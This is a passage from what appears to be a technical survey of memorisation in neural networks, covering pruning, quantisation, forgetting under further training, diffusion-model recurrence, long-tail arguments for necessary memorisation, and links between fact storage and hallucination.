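*Pruning as a Defense* (2025) reports that language models reproduce less memorised text as more of their weights are deleted, though their perplexity also rises. Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro (2026), in *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories*, removed whole attention heads, the units that make up attention layers. They gave each head a switch and trained the switches to turn off as many heads as possible without raising the loss on Wikipedia text. For Pythia 2.8B, this removed 396 of 1,024 heads. The pruned model could still complete 2,875 of 20,000 memorised sequences from a 32-token prompt, and its perplexity on other Wikipedia text fell slightly, from 7.56 to 7.32.

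Removing the same number of heads at random left 4,326 sequences but raised perplexity to 18.30. Recitation broke down either way, so careful selection of the heads mainly protected ordinary prediction. That protection may be partly specific to Wikipedia, since the researchers used Wikipedia both to choose the heads and to measure perplexity.

*Quantisation* rounds every weight to a format with fewer bits, which damages each one a little. In *Bits and Memories*, Sasi (2026) tested Pythia models on sequences they were known to have memorised, prompting them with 32 tokens and having them complete the next 32. The table compares each rounded model with its unrounded version.

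| Parameters | Memorised sequences kept, 8 bits | Rise in perplexity, 8 bits | Memorised sequences kept, 4 bits | Rise in perplexity, 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 160 million | 97% | 2% | 39% | 41% |
| 410 million | 97% | 1% | 27% | 73% |
| 1 billion | 99.5% | 0.3% | 72% | 4% |

Sasi concludes that rounding destroys memorised text faster than general capability, but still leaves too much memorised text to protect privacy. The second conclusion is well supported for the largest model. Sasi also expects more memorised text to survive in larger models, but the surviving share fell from the smallest model to the middle one and then rose in the largest, so three sizes are not enough to establish a trend.

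The first conclusion depends on whether memorisation is measured per sequence or per token. Sasi divides log m by log c, where m is the share of memorised sequences kept and c is the original perplexity divided by the new one. The ratios range from 1.5 to 8, and a ratio above 1 is supposed to mean that memorised text disappears faster. But log c is the change in average loss per token, while m counts only sequences with 32 correct tokens in a row. If each token independently had a 99 percent chance of surviving, only 72 percent of sequences would survive, which is the share kept by the largest model. Dividing log m by 32 brings all of Sasi's ratios below 1. A fairer test would compare the rise in loss per token on memorised and ordinary text.

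Individual memorised tokens may be hard to remove. Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro measured the gap between the model's scores for its two most likely next tokens. In the original Pythia 2.8B, the gap averaged 8.8 on memorised text and 2.0 on other text. After pruning, it was still 3.6 on memorised text, compared with 1.9 on other text, so the model had kept traces of passages it could no longer recite in full. Merullo and colleagues' recitation figures may likewise overstate how much memorisation was removed, but their image experiment does not have this problem because each memorised item was a single label.

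### Adding a bottleneck after training

One can restrict the information that reaches a model's output instead of removing weights. El Zein, Kumar and Henderson (2026), in *An Information Bottleneck for Post-hoc Memorization Mitigation in LLMs*, inserted a new layer just before the part of a language model that turns its final representations into predictions. They froze the original weights and trained only the new layer. The layer's loss is the ordinary log loss plus a penalty on information, much like the loss in the variational bottleneck of Alemi and colleagues. For comparison, they trained an ordinary transformer layer in the same place on the same data.

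They then counted the passages from well-known books that the model had at least a one in 1,000 chance of continuing exactly. The passages are overlapping windows of 100 tokens, so one memorised page can count many times. These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B:

| Book | Original model | With an ordinary layer | With the bottleneck |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Animal Farm* | 1,506 | 502 | 106 |
| *The Fellowship of the Ring* | 1,454 | 556 | 48 |
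| *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy* | 1,485 | 974 | 351 |
| *Crime and Punishment* | 1,432 | 1,219 | 957 |

The control showed that much of the reduction for the first two books came from adding any trained layer. The bottleneck reduced the counts further for every book. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, accuracy fell from 64.0 to 59.8 percent with the bottleneck and to 60.0 percent with the ordinary layer, so the penalty on information caused almost none of the drop. Qwen3 8B lost only 0.2 points.

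The new layers were trained on examples of step-by-step reasoning, and the benchmarks cover knowledge, reasoning and following instructions. None of the benchmarks measures whether the bottleneck also made the model worse at predicting novels it had not memorised. If it did, part of the reduction would come from the model getting worse at literary prose in general. El Zein and colleagues also acknowledge that the memorised text remains in the frozen weights. Anyone with access to the model can restore the original behaviour by removing the layer. The experiment therefore compressed the network's output without reducing the amount of memorised data in its weights.

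Edits to the weights themselves may not be permanent either. Merullo and colleagues warn that memorised passages are likely to resurface if someone trains the edited model further.

### Further training

In *Measuring Forgetting of Memorized Training Examples* (2022), Jagielski, Thakkar and colleagues count an example as forgotten when an attacker can no longer tell whether the model trained on it. They trained pairs of models on data that differed only by a few added examples, continued training both without those examples, and tested at intervals whether an attack could still detect or recover them.

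The examples added to a speech recognition model's training data were secret phrases, each repeated 20 times. The researchers measured each phrase's *exposure*, the number of bits by which the model narrows the search for it among all possible secrets. An exposure of 14 means the phrase ranks in about the top 1/16,000 of the model's guesses. Average exposure fell from 14.0 to 5.6 within 10,000 steps of the last repetition, and to about 2 after another 40,000, slightly above the level for phrases that were not in the training data. A language model forgot strings of random tokens within 10,000 steps, but their exposure had only reached about 2 before that.

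Repetition slowed forgetting. The attack's precision took about 20,000 steps to fall below 70 percent when an image classifier had seen the added images ten times, but fell below that level within 200 steps when it had seen them only once. The classifier also forgot difficult images more slowly than easy ones. In a simplified case where training estimates an average, Jagielski and colleagues prove that the detectable trace of one example is at most proportional to 1/k after k further steps, and that this limit is higher for unusual examples.

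An example that seems forgotten may still have left information in the weights. Jagielski and colleagues considered an attacker who knows all the other training data and the exact order in which the network saw it, and so can repeat the training with and without the example and compare the results. In a small experiment, this attacker identified the added examples with 97 percent accuracy long after the network had last seen them, while an attacker without this knowledge became steadily less accurate. Forgetting in this sense, like epiplexity, depends on what the observer knows.

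Other studies of language models also found that memorised details fade. *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?* (2024) found that the effect of even 12 repetitions of a test question in the training data can disappear after enough further training. In *Understanding Memorisation in LLMs* (2024), models that learned one random string after another forgot the earlier ones, but more slowly as the number of strings grew. *Memorization Without Overfitting* (2022) reports that the share of a batch that a model remembers does not fall below a certain floor. That study counts correctly predicted tokens, so the floor may include some that the model could have guessed without memorising them.

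General skills also fade with retraining. In *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026), small models that had learned to predict English got worse at it after training on Spanish. They forgot less when the Spanish training used a lower learning rate or penalised drift from their earlier predictions. In one experiment from *FOREVER* (2026), a 600-million-parameter model learned a series of tasks, and its loss on earlier tasks rose about seven times faster soon after it moved on to new ones than it did later.

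These studies use different models and measures, so they don't establish whether memorised data or learned structure fades faster. They also differ in what the models continued to train on, which affects the answer. The networks of Jagielski and colleagues continued to train on the original source, which kept their general skills in use, and only the added examples were removed. The English models stopped training on their original source. A skill that the new data doesn't use can fade just as a memorised phrase does, so this test also depends heavily on how often training uses the relevant information.

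*An Empirical Study of Example Forgetting during Deep Neural Network Learning* (Toneva, Sordoni and colleagues, 2018) uses "forgetting" in a different sense, counting a forgetting event whenever a network starts to misclassify a training example that it had classified correctly. Some examples were never forgotten, and these were largely the same in networks of different designs. A network can keep classifying an image correctly because it has learned the general rule, even if it retains nothing about that image in particular. Networks also did just as well on new data after the researchers removed a significant fraction of the training set.

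### Networks trained on separate samples

Diffusion models, the image generators that work by removing noise, offer a striking demonstration of recurrence. Kadkhodaie, Simoncelli and colleagues use the fact that a good enough noise remover determines the whole distribution of images. Suppose y is a clean image x plus Gaussian noise of variance $\sigma^2$. The remover with the lowest squared error outputs the average of all clean images that could have produced y, written $\mathbb{E}[x \mid y]$, and

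$$\nabla \log p_\sigma(y) = \frac{\mathbb{E}[x \mid y] - y}{\sigma^2}$$

where $p_\sigma$ is the distribution of noisy images. The left-hand side is the direction in which noisy images become more probable most quickly. Following these directions from pure noise, with decreasing noise levels, produces a new image. Two networks that remove noise identically therefore generate images from the same distribution.

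In *Generalization in diffusion models arises from geometry-adaptive harmonic representations*, Kadkhodaie, Simoncelli and colleagues (2023) trained two networks on non-overlapping sets of face photographs from the same collection, with duplicates removed, and had both generate an image from the same starting noise. With 1 to 100 training images each, the networks produced near copies of their own training images, so the two outputs were different faces. With 1,000, the outputs resembled distorted training images. With 100,000, the networks generated almost the same face, and it did not resemble the closest image in either training set. At that size, the networks also had the same error when removing noise from training images and new ones.

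This is better evidence of learned structure than a small generalisation gap alone. Nothing specific to one set of photographs could have reached the other network, so whatever the networks share must come from the common source or from their common design. Pai and colleagues, who measured such agreement in bits, also prove that it limits copying. On average, the share of a model's images that are copies of its own training data is at most

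$$q + \sqrt{1 - 2^{-I(\Phi;\hat X)}}$$

where $I(\Phi;\hat X)$ is the model information and q is the share of images matching that training set among the pooled output of models trained on all possible samples. With 0.01 bits of model information, copies can exceed q by at most about 8 percentage points.

The networks' outputs may also agree because the networks share a design. Kadkhodaie and colleagues studied the effect of that design in networks that remove noise by describing an image as a sum of patterns and shrinking each one. In a simple version, the best factor for a pattern of strength $s$ is $s^2/(s^2+\sigma^2)$, where $\sigma^2$ is the noise variance. A pattern with $s^2$ nine times the noise variance keeps 90 percent of its size, and one with $s^2$ a quarter of the noise variance keeps 20 percent. The networks tended to use wave-like patterns that follow the image's contours,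 which is close to the best choice for images made of smooth regions with smooth edges. But they also used some of these patterns when trained on artificial images for which a smaller set would have been better, so networks with the same bias can agree on a slightly wrong answer.

### Two hard cases

A passage that occurs thousands of times in the training data can pass all three tests. After Merullo and colleagues' edit, both sizes of OLMo2 still continued "We the People of the United States" with the correct words of the Constitution. Repetition slows forgetting, and further training on similar text would also keep refreshing the passage. Any large sample of web text contains the Constitution, so models trained on separate samples should all be able to recite it. Pai and colleagues' limit on copying does not rule this out, because such a passage also raises q. Kadkhodaie and colleagues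 similarly had to filter out duplicates, because near-identical photographs in both sets could have made the networks agree.

However, the edit also impaired recall of some famous passages. The seven-billion-parameter model no longer continued the witches' chant from *Macbeth* correctly, and it gave London as the location of the Dursleys' home in *Harry Potter*. The historical quotations survived more often than ordinary memorised passages, but a quotation needed only eight correct tokens to count as surviving, compared with 48 for an ordinary passage.

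Whether the Constitution is a counterexample depends on what durability is meant to detect. Its text helps a model predict new documents from the same source, so it counts as learned structure under the definition used here, even though the model has stored it word for word. In that sense, durability correctly indicates structure. But it would be a misleading test for general rules, because a long arbitrary string can be as durable as a rule if the source repeats it often enough.

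Arithmetic, by contrast, follows exact rules but was among the abilities that the edit damaged most. Merullo and colleagues suggest that the model may have memorised many individual sums, or that it may calculate with a precise mechanism that few other tasks use. The experiment cannot distinguish these explanations, because removing either the memorised sums or the mechanism would produce wrong answers. Arithmetic is not inherently fragile, since the small network that Nanda and colleagues studied performed slightly better after they removed everything except its rotation algorithm. However, adding numbers was that network's only task, so every example used the algorithm.

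Arithmetic would probably do better on the recurrence test than on the pruning test, because models trained on separate large samples of text should mostly agree on sums, whether they calculate the answers or have memorised the common ones. Agreement on rare, long sums would be more informative, since separate samples are unlikely to share them. Failing the pruning test is therefore weak evidence that an ability rests on memorised data.

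### Stable regularities and compact accidents

Damage to the weights also tests something different from what philosophers usually mean by a stable regularity. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, which argues that compression is necessary for understanding but not sufficient, proposes changing the situation instead of the network. Let ω be a situation, such as a photographed scene, and π a change that should not affect the answer, such as different lighting. A system S that has not merely memorised its data should satisfy

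$$\hat p(S, \omega) \approx \hat p(S, \pi(\omega))$$

for every situation in the intended domain and every change in a chosen family, where $\hat p$ is the system's prediction.

The argument starts from the idea that a pattern is real only if it describes the data more briefly than a full list would and supports reliable predictions. An image classifier that recognises cows by the grass behind them uses a rule that describes its training labels briefly, but it fails for a cow on a beach. Testing whether its answers stay stable when the background changes would expose this shortcut. The paper rightly treats stability as necessary but not sufficient, since a system that always gives the same answer is perfectly stable. Someone also has to decide which changes preserve the relevant structure, because the background matters if the task is to name the landscape rather than the animal.

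This test can give a different result from each of the three tests of durability. The grass shortcut might survive pruning because the network uses it for thousands of images, and it might recur in every network trained on photographs from the same source. A precise method of addition might give correct answers however someone words the problem, but still fail when a few weights are removed.

Dittrich and Kinne (2025), in *The Information-Theoretic Imperative and Compression Efficiency*, argue that compression can favour stable regularities if the data cover enough different conditions. A shortcut needs extra bits to encode its mistakes in every environment where the accidental correlation fails, and this "exception tax" grows roughly in proportion to the number of such environments. For example, suppose a shortcut takes 100 fewer bits to describe than the true rule but needs 20 extra bits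 in each environment where it fails. The total description lengths are equal at five such environments, and the true rule gives the shorter description when there are more.

Dittrich and Kinne predict that such a crossover exists, but say this still needs to be tested in real networks. The argument also implies that if grass is behind every cow in the data, the shortest description will keep using grass to recognise cows, however well the network compresses.

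## Why accurate learning can require keeping incompressible data

Dittrich and Kinne's argument assumes that the data contain a general rule and that enough variety will reveal it. But for some training examples, nothing else in the training set reveals the rule behind the label. Feldman (2019) argues in *Does Learning Require Memorization?* that an accurate learner often has to store the labels of such examples individually, including some that turn out to be useless.

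### The long-tail argument

The argument rests on five premises:

1. The data are a mixture of many distinct groups. Photographs of birds, for instance, show many species from different angles and in different surroundings.
2. Many groups are rare, but together they make up a large share of the data. The training set therefore contains many *singletons*, examples that are the only members of their group.
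3. The learner cannot infer a singleton's label from the other examples.
4. A learner that gets the singleton right will usually also get new members of its group right.
5. The learner doesn't know how common each group is. A singleton could come from a group that makes up one in n of all data, where n is the size of the training set, or from one so rare that it will never appear again.

A learner that does not store the labels of singletons therefore loses accuracy on new members of their groups. It cannot store only the useful labels, because it cannot distinguish them from the rest.

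Feldman shows that the learner's expected error exceeds the lowest achievable error by at least $\tau_1$ for every singleton it gets wrong, where

$$\tau_1 = \frac{\mathbb{E}[\alpha^2(1-\alpha)^{n-1}]}{\mathbb{E}[\alpha(1-\alpha)^{n-1}]}$$

and α is the frequency of a group. Since a group appears exactly once with a probability proportional to $\alpha(1-\alpha)^{n-1}$, $\tau_1$ is the average frequency of the groups that appear once.

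Suppose 200 of 1,000 training examples are singletons, each the only example from its group, and there are ten equally common labels. If each of these groups makes up one in 1,000 of all data, together they make up 20 percent of new data. A learner that doesn't store the singletons and guesses the labels for these groups gets nine in ten wrong, which lowers its overall accuracy by 18 percentage points. If each group makes up only one in a million, accuracy falls by 0.018 points.

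Suppose that 100 of the singletons come from each kind of group. Storing all 200 labels takes about 664 bits, and half of those bits are almost useless. But a learner that stored a random half of the labels would save 332 bits and lose 4.5 points of accuracy.

Description length is a poor guide to whether a learner should store a singleton's label. As with random labels, storing it doesn't shorten the total description, even if it would help with new data. Feldman finds that a learner using standard generalisation bounds to decide how many labels to store would store no singletons, because those bounds must hold even if every singleton comes from a group that will never reappear.

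Feldman also calculates the extra error from not fitting singletons for a typical long-tailed distribution, in which the i-th most common group has a frequency proportional to 1/i. With 50,000 groups and 50,000 examples, about 17 percent of the examples are singletons and $\tau_1$ is about 0.47/n. With ten classes, a learner that fails to fit the singletons has an error about 7 percentage points above the optimum of 15 percent. However, the extra error is negligible if no groups have a frequency near 1/n, even when there are many singletons.

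The argument extends to wrong labels. If a singleton's label is more likely to be right than any alternative, storing it is the best policy, even though the learner will then store some errors. The learner does not need to store a wrong label in a well-represented group, because the other members reveal the right one.

Feldman calls a label memorised if the learner would probably get it wrong without having seen that example. This definition includes cases of both learned structure and memorised data, as this report defines them. The correct label of a rare group counts as learned structure because it helps to predict new data, even though no rule shortens it. A singleton's wrong label is memorised data. The argument therefore shows that structure can be incompressible and that a learner may have to keep some memorised data to learn it.

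### A test on image networks

Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, tested this account on real images. They trained 4,000 networks on MNIST, 4,000 on CIFAR-100 (small photographs in 100 classes) and 2,000 on ImageNet, each on a random 70 percent of the training images. They compared networks trained with and without a given image to estimate how much training on it improved accuracy on that image and on each test image.

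On ImageNet, including an image in training raised the chance of classifying it correctly by at least 30 percentage points for about 32 percent of the training images. Removing these images lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 points, compared with 2.6 points for removing the same number of random images. The difference is modest, perhaps because the memorised images included mislabelled ones and outliers as well as unusual but valid examples.

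A more specific prediction is that many memorised images should each help the network classify one or a few similar test images. Feldman and Zhang looked for pairs of a memorised training image and a test image of the same class, where training on the first raised accuracy on the second by at least 15 percentage points.

| | MNIST | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs found | 35 | 1,015 | 1,641 |
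| Test images affected | 33 | 888 | 1,462 |
| Share of the test set | 0.3% | 8.9% | 2.9% |
| Test images that depended on one training image | 31 | 774 | 1,298 |

Removing the training images in the CIFAR-100 pairs reduced overall accuracy from 76.1 to 73.5 percent. On the 888 affected test images, it fell from 72.1 to 45.4 percent, which accounts for nearly all of the overall drop.

The most influential pairs were almost always near-duplicates or photographs taken together, so they provide little evidence about rare groups. But more than 80 percent of the pairs were less influential, and most of these showed similar objects in unrelated photographs. The experiment also removed images instead of preventing networks from memorising them. It therefore shows that accuracy can depend on a single example, but not that the network must store that example separately.

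In a side experiment that bears directly on compressed representations, they trained a network on all of CIFAR-100, froze everything except the last layer, and repeated the test by retraining only that layer. The number of strongly memorised images fell from 18,099 to 38. The frozen layers had already placed the memorised images close to others of their class, so the last layer could classify them without being trained on them. Memorisation can therefore produce tight clusters of training examples.

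*Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) suggests that memorising rare examples can also help a network handle new combinations of rare features.

### When irrelevant details are necessary

In *When is Memorization of Irrelevant Training Data Necessary for High-Accuracy Learning?*, Brown, Bun and colleagues prove that for some tasks, every learner with near-optimal accuracy must keep much of the information in whole examples, not just their labels, which are only a few bits each. For n examples of d binary digits each, the information that the weights W hold about the sample S beyond what the source P reveals, written $I(S;W \mid P)$, must be at least a constant fraction of nd bits.

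In one classification task, members of each group share the values of a few binary digits, and coin flips decide the rest. Suppose each group has 500 fixed digits out of 10,000, and the learner sees one example from each of 1,000 groups before having to name the group of a new example. Two members of the same group agree on the 500 fixed digits and about half of the others, or about 5,250 digits. Unrelated examples agree on about 5,000, give or take 50. A learner that has stored its examples in full can therefore usually find the right group. But it cannot discard the 9,500 irrelevant digits, because one example doesn't show which digits are fixed.

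A learner given the fixed digits would need to store far less. For each group, it could store the positions and values of 20 fixed digits in about 290 bits, and an unrelated example would match all 20 only about one time in a million.

The proof treats learning as a game. Alice has one example from each group and sends Bob a single message, which he must use to label a new example that only he has seen. They can use any learning algorithm as a strategy, with Alice sending the trained model as her message. If every successful message must contain a lot of information about Alice's examples, so must every accurate model.

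In another task, each group has its own random string of digits. A training example gives the group's name and a noisy copy of the start of its string, and the learner has to predict the next digit. Bob might be asked about any position, so Alice has to send her whole copy, including the errors, which she cannot correct because she has only one copy. If one digit in ten is wrong, each digit carries about 0.47 bits that even someone who knew the true string could not predict. For this task, Brown and colleagues prove that the model must contain nearly all the information in a large subset of its training examples.

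The stored details can also be recovered. Brown and colleagues trained logistic regression models and neural networks on synthetic data of the first kind. They recovered more than 97 percent of the singletons' digits on average by querying these models. They point out that the examples a learner must memorise, which are unique and come from small groups, are also the most likely to be sensitive.

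### How more examples reduce the requirement

*Trade-offs in Data Memorization via Strong Data Processing Inequalities* (Feldman, Kornowski and Lyu, 2025) extends these results to groups with several training examples. The proof uses the fact that when two members of a group are only weakly related, anything computed from the training set contains at most ρ times as much information about a new member as about the training set, where ρ is small.

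An accurate model must have some information about new members, so it must have at least 1/ρ times as much about its training examples. Some of this is information about the source, which does not count as memorised data. If that part is at most a fraction τ, then

$$I(S;W \mid P) \ge \frac{1-\tau}{\rho}\, I(W;X)$$

where X is a new member of the group. If half of the test examples come from the group, keeping the error rate at or below one third requires $I(W;X)$ to be at least 1/3 of a bit.

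For example, suppose each member of a group consists of 10,000 Gaussian measurements, and the corresponding measurements of any two members have a correlation of 0.01. Then ρ is $0.01^2 = 0.0001$ and τ is 0.01. A model that learns from one example must memorise at least 3,300 bits to get that third of a bit.

With n examples from a group, the amount a learner must memorise falls roughly in proportion to 1/n. In a version of the fixed-digit task, it falls about fourfold with each extra example, because the random digits soon differ between examples. A group with many training examples therefore adds much less to the necessary memorisation than one with few. In both cases, simple learners memorise little more than the minimum.

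Other recent papers appear to conflict on whether memorisation is necessary. *Information Complexity of Stochastic Convex Optimization* (2024) shows that for some optimisation problems, an adversary can identify a significant fraction of any accurate learner's training examples. In *Tighter CMI-Based Generalization Bounds via Stochastic Projection and Quantization*, Sefidgaran, Nadjahi and Zaidi (2025) reply that every learner has a counterpart with comparable generalisation error that does not memorise. They construct it by randomly projecting the weights onto far fewer dimensions and rounding the result.

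But they use "generalisation error" to mean the generalisation gap, and a comparable gap does not by itself mean comparable accuracy. *Tighter Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds via a Novel Class of Change of Measure* (2026) concludes that whether memorisation is necessary depends on the definition and on the form of the model, which seems the right reading of the two results.

### Rules, facts and hallucination

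Language models have to learn rules and also store facts that no rule predicts. *Learning Rules, Memorizing Facts* (Xu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) relates hallucination, meaning plausible but false statements, to the storage these facts require.

They start with a world that has no rules, following *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality* (2026). A small random subset of many plausible claims is true, and training includes every true claim. The model gives each claim a score and accepts those above a threshold. Let α be the share of true claims it accepts, β the share of false claims it accepts, and R the number of bits per fact that its scores reveal about which claims are true. When true claims are very rare,

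$$\beta \ge 2^{-(R + h(\alpha))/\alpha}$$

where $h(\alpha)$ is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability α. If the model accepts every true claim, this becomes $\beta \ge 2^{-R}$. The reason is that accepting only a fraction β of the claims narrows down the possible true ones by that factor, which takes $\log_2(1/\beta)$ bits for each fact.

A model with 3 bits of memory per fact that accepts every true claim must also accept at least 12.5 percent of false ones. For a person's birthday, it would accept about 45 of the 364 wrong dates. Raising the threshold until the model accepts only half of the true claims lowers the minimum share of false claims it must accept to 0.4 percent. A stricter threshold can therefore reduce hallucination, but only by making the model reject facts it was trained on.

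Xu and colleagues then add rules. From "Alice's father is Bob" and "Bob's mother is Carol", a model that knows the rule can infer that Carol is Alice's grandmother. Let Θ be the rules, B the basic facts, F the full set of facts that follow from both, and U the choice of which facts appear in training. The information in the weights about the training set splits exactly into three parts:

$$I(W;S) = I(W;\Theta) + I(W;B \mid \Theta) + I(W;U \mid F)$$

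A network can store information about rules, about basic facts, and about which facts happened to be in the training set. Information about the rules and basic facts is learned structure, because it helps to predict new data from the same world. Information about which facts were included is memorised data, similar to what Morris and colleagues call unintended memorisation.

Rules, facts and memorised training data compete for the same capacity. Suppose a model can hold 10,000 bits and has to accept all of 1,000 basic facts. If it uses 4,000 bits for rules, it has 6 bits left per fact and must accept at least 1.6 percent of false claims. If it uses another 3,000 bits to record which facts it saw, the minimum rises to 12.5 percent. Memorising data and learning rules can therefore both cause hallucination by taking up capacity. A model can have a small generalisation gap and correct rules and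 still hallucinate, because it has too little capacity left for the facts.

Xu and colleagues trained small transformers on artificial facts of this kind. They set the threshold just low enough to accept every true fact, then counted the false basic claims the models accepted. With the numbers of basic and derived facts fixed, models of the same size generally accepted more false claims when there were 6,400 rules than when there were 16 or 256. Larger models accepted fewer false claims.

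This agrees with the theory but doesn't confirm its explanation. The threshold depends on the lowest-scoring true fact, which could be a derived fact that was not in the training data. A model that failed to learn one rule might therefore accept many false basic claims, even if it had stored the basic facts well. Xu and colleagues did not measure the three kinds of information directly.

### When the storage is avoidable

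All the arguments for necessary memorisation depend on rarity, which may decrease with scale. Brown and colleagues note that with N equally common groups, a sample somewhat larger than N log N will probably contain no singletons. In Feldman's example with 50,000 groups, a hundred times as much data would leave only about seven singletons among five million examples. But if the number of groups also grew a hundredfold, about 14 percent of examples would still be singletons. New people, companies and events keep adding groups to text, so rarity is more likely to persist for facts than for grammar. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) says it is unclear whether the theorems apply to more typical datasets.

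Xu and colleagues point out that a model can also look facts up in an external store instead of keeping them in its weights. A description of the whole system would still have to include the store, so this doesn't reduce the total information needed. But a short description of the weights would be more informative, because a model that looks up its facts needs to hold less incompressible data in them.

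When a model must store facts in its weights, training on fewer of them can improve recall. Ye, Feldman and Talwar (2026) show in *Cram Less to Fit More* that models recall facts less accurately than their capacity allows when the training data contain more facts than they can store. The shortfall is worse when some facts are much more common than others. They propose using the training loss to choose a smaller set of facts to train on.

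In principle, one can distinguish necessary storage from needless storage. A model that has seen one example of a group may need to store that example's random digits, but a model that has seen a hundred and still stores the random digits of each is wasting capacity. Excess description length reflects part of this difference, because it counts stored bits only when they improve predictions for new data. When a group has only one training example, one cannot tell from the training set alone which stored details were worth keeping, but one can with a second sample from the same source.
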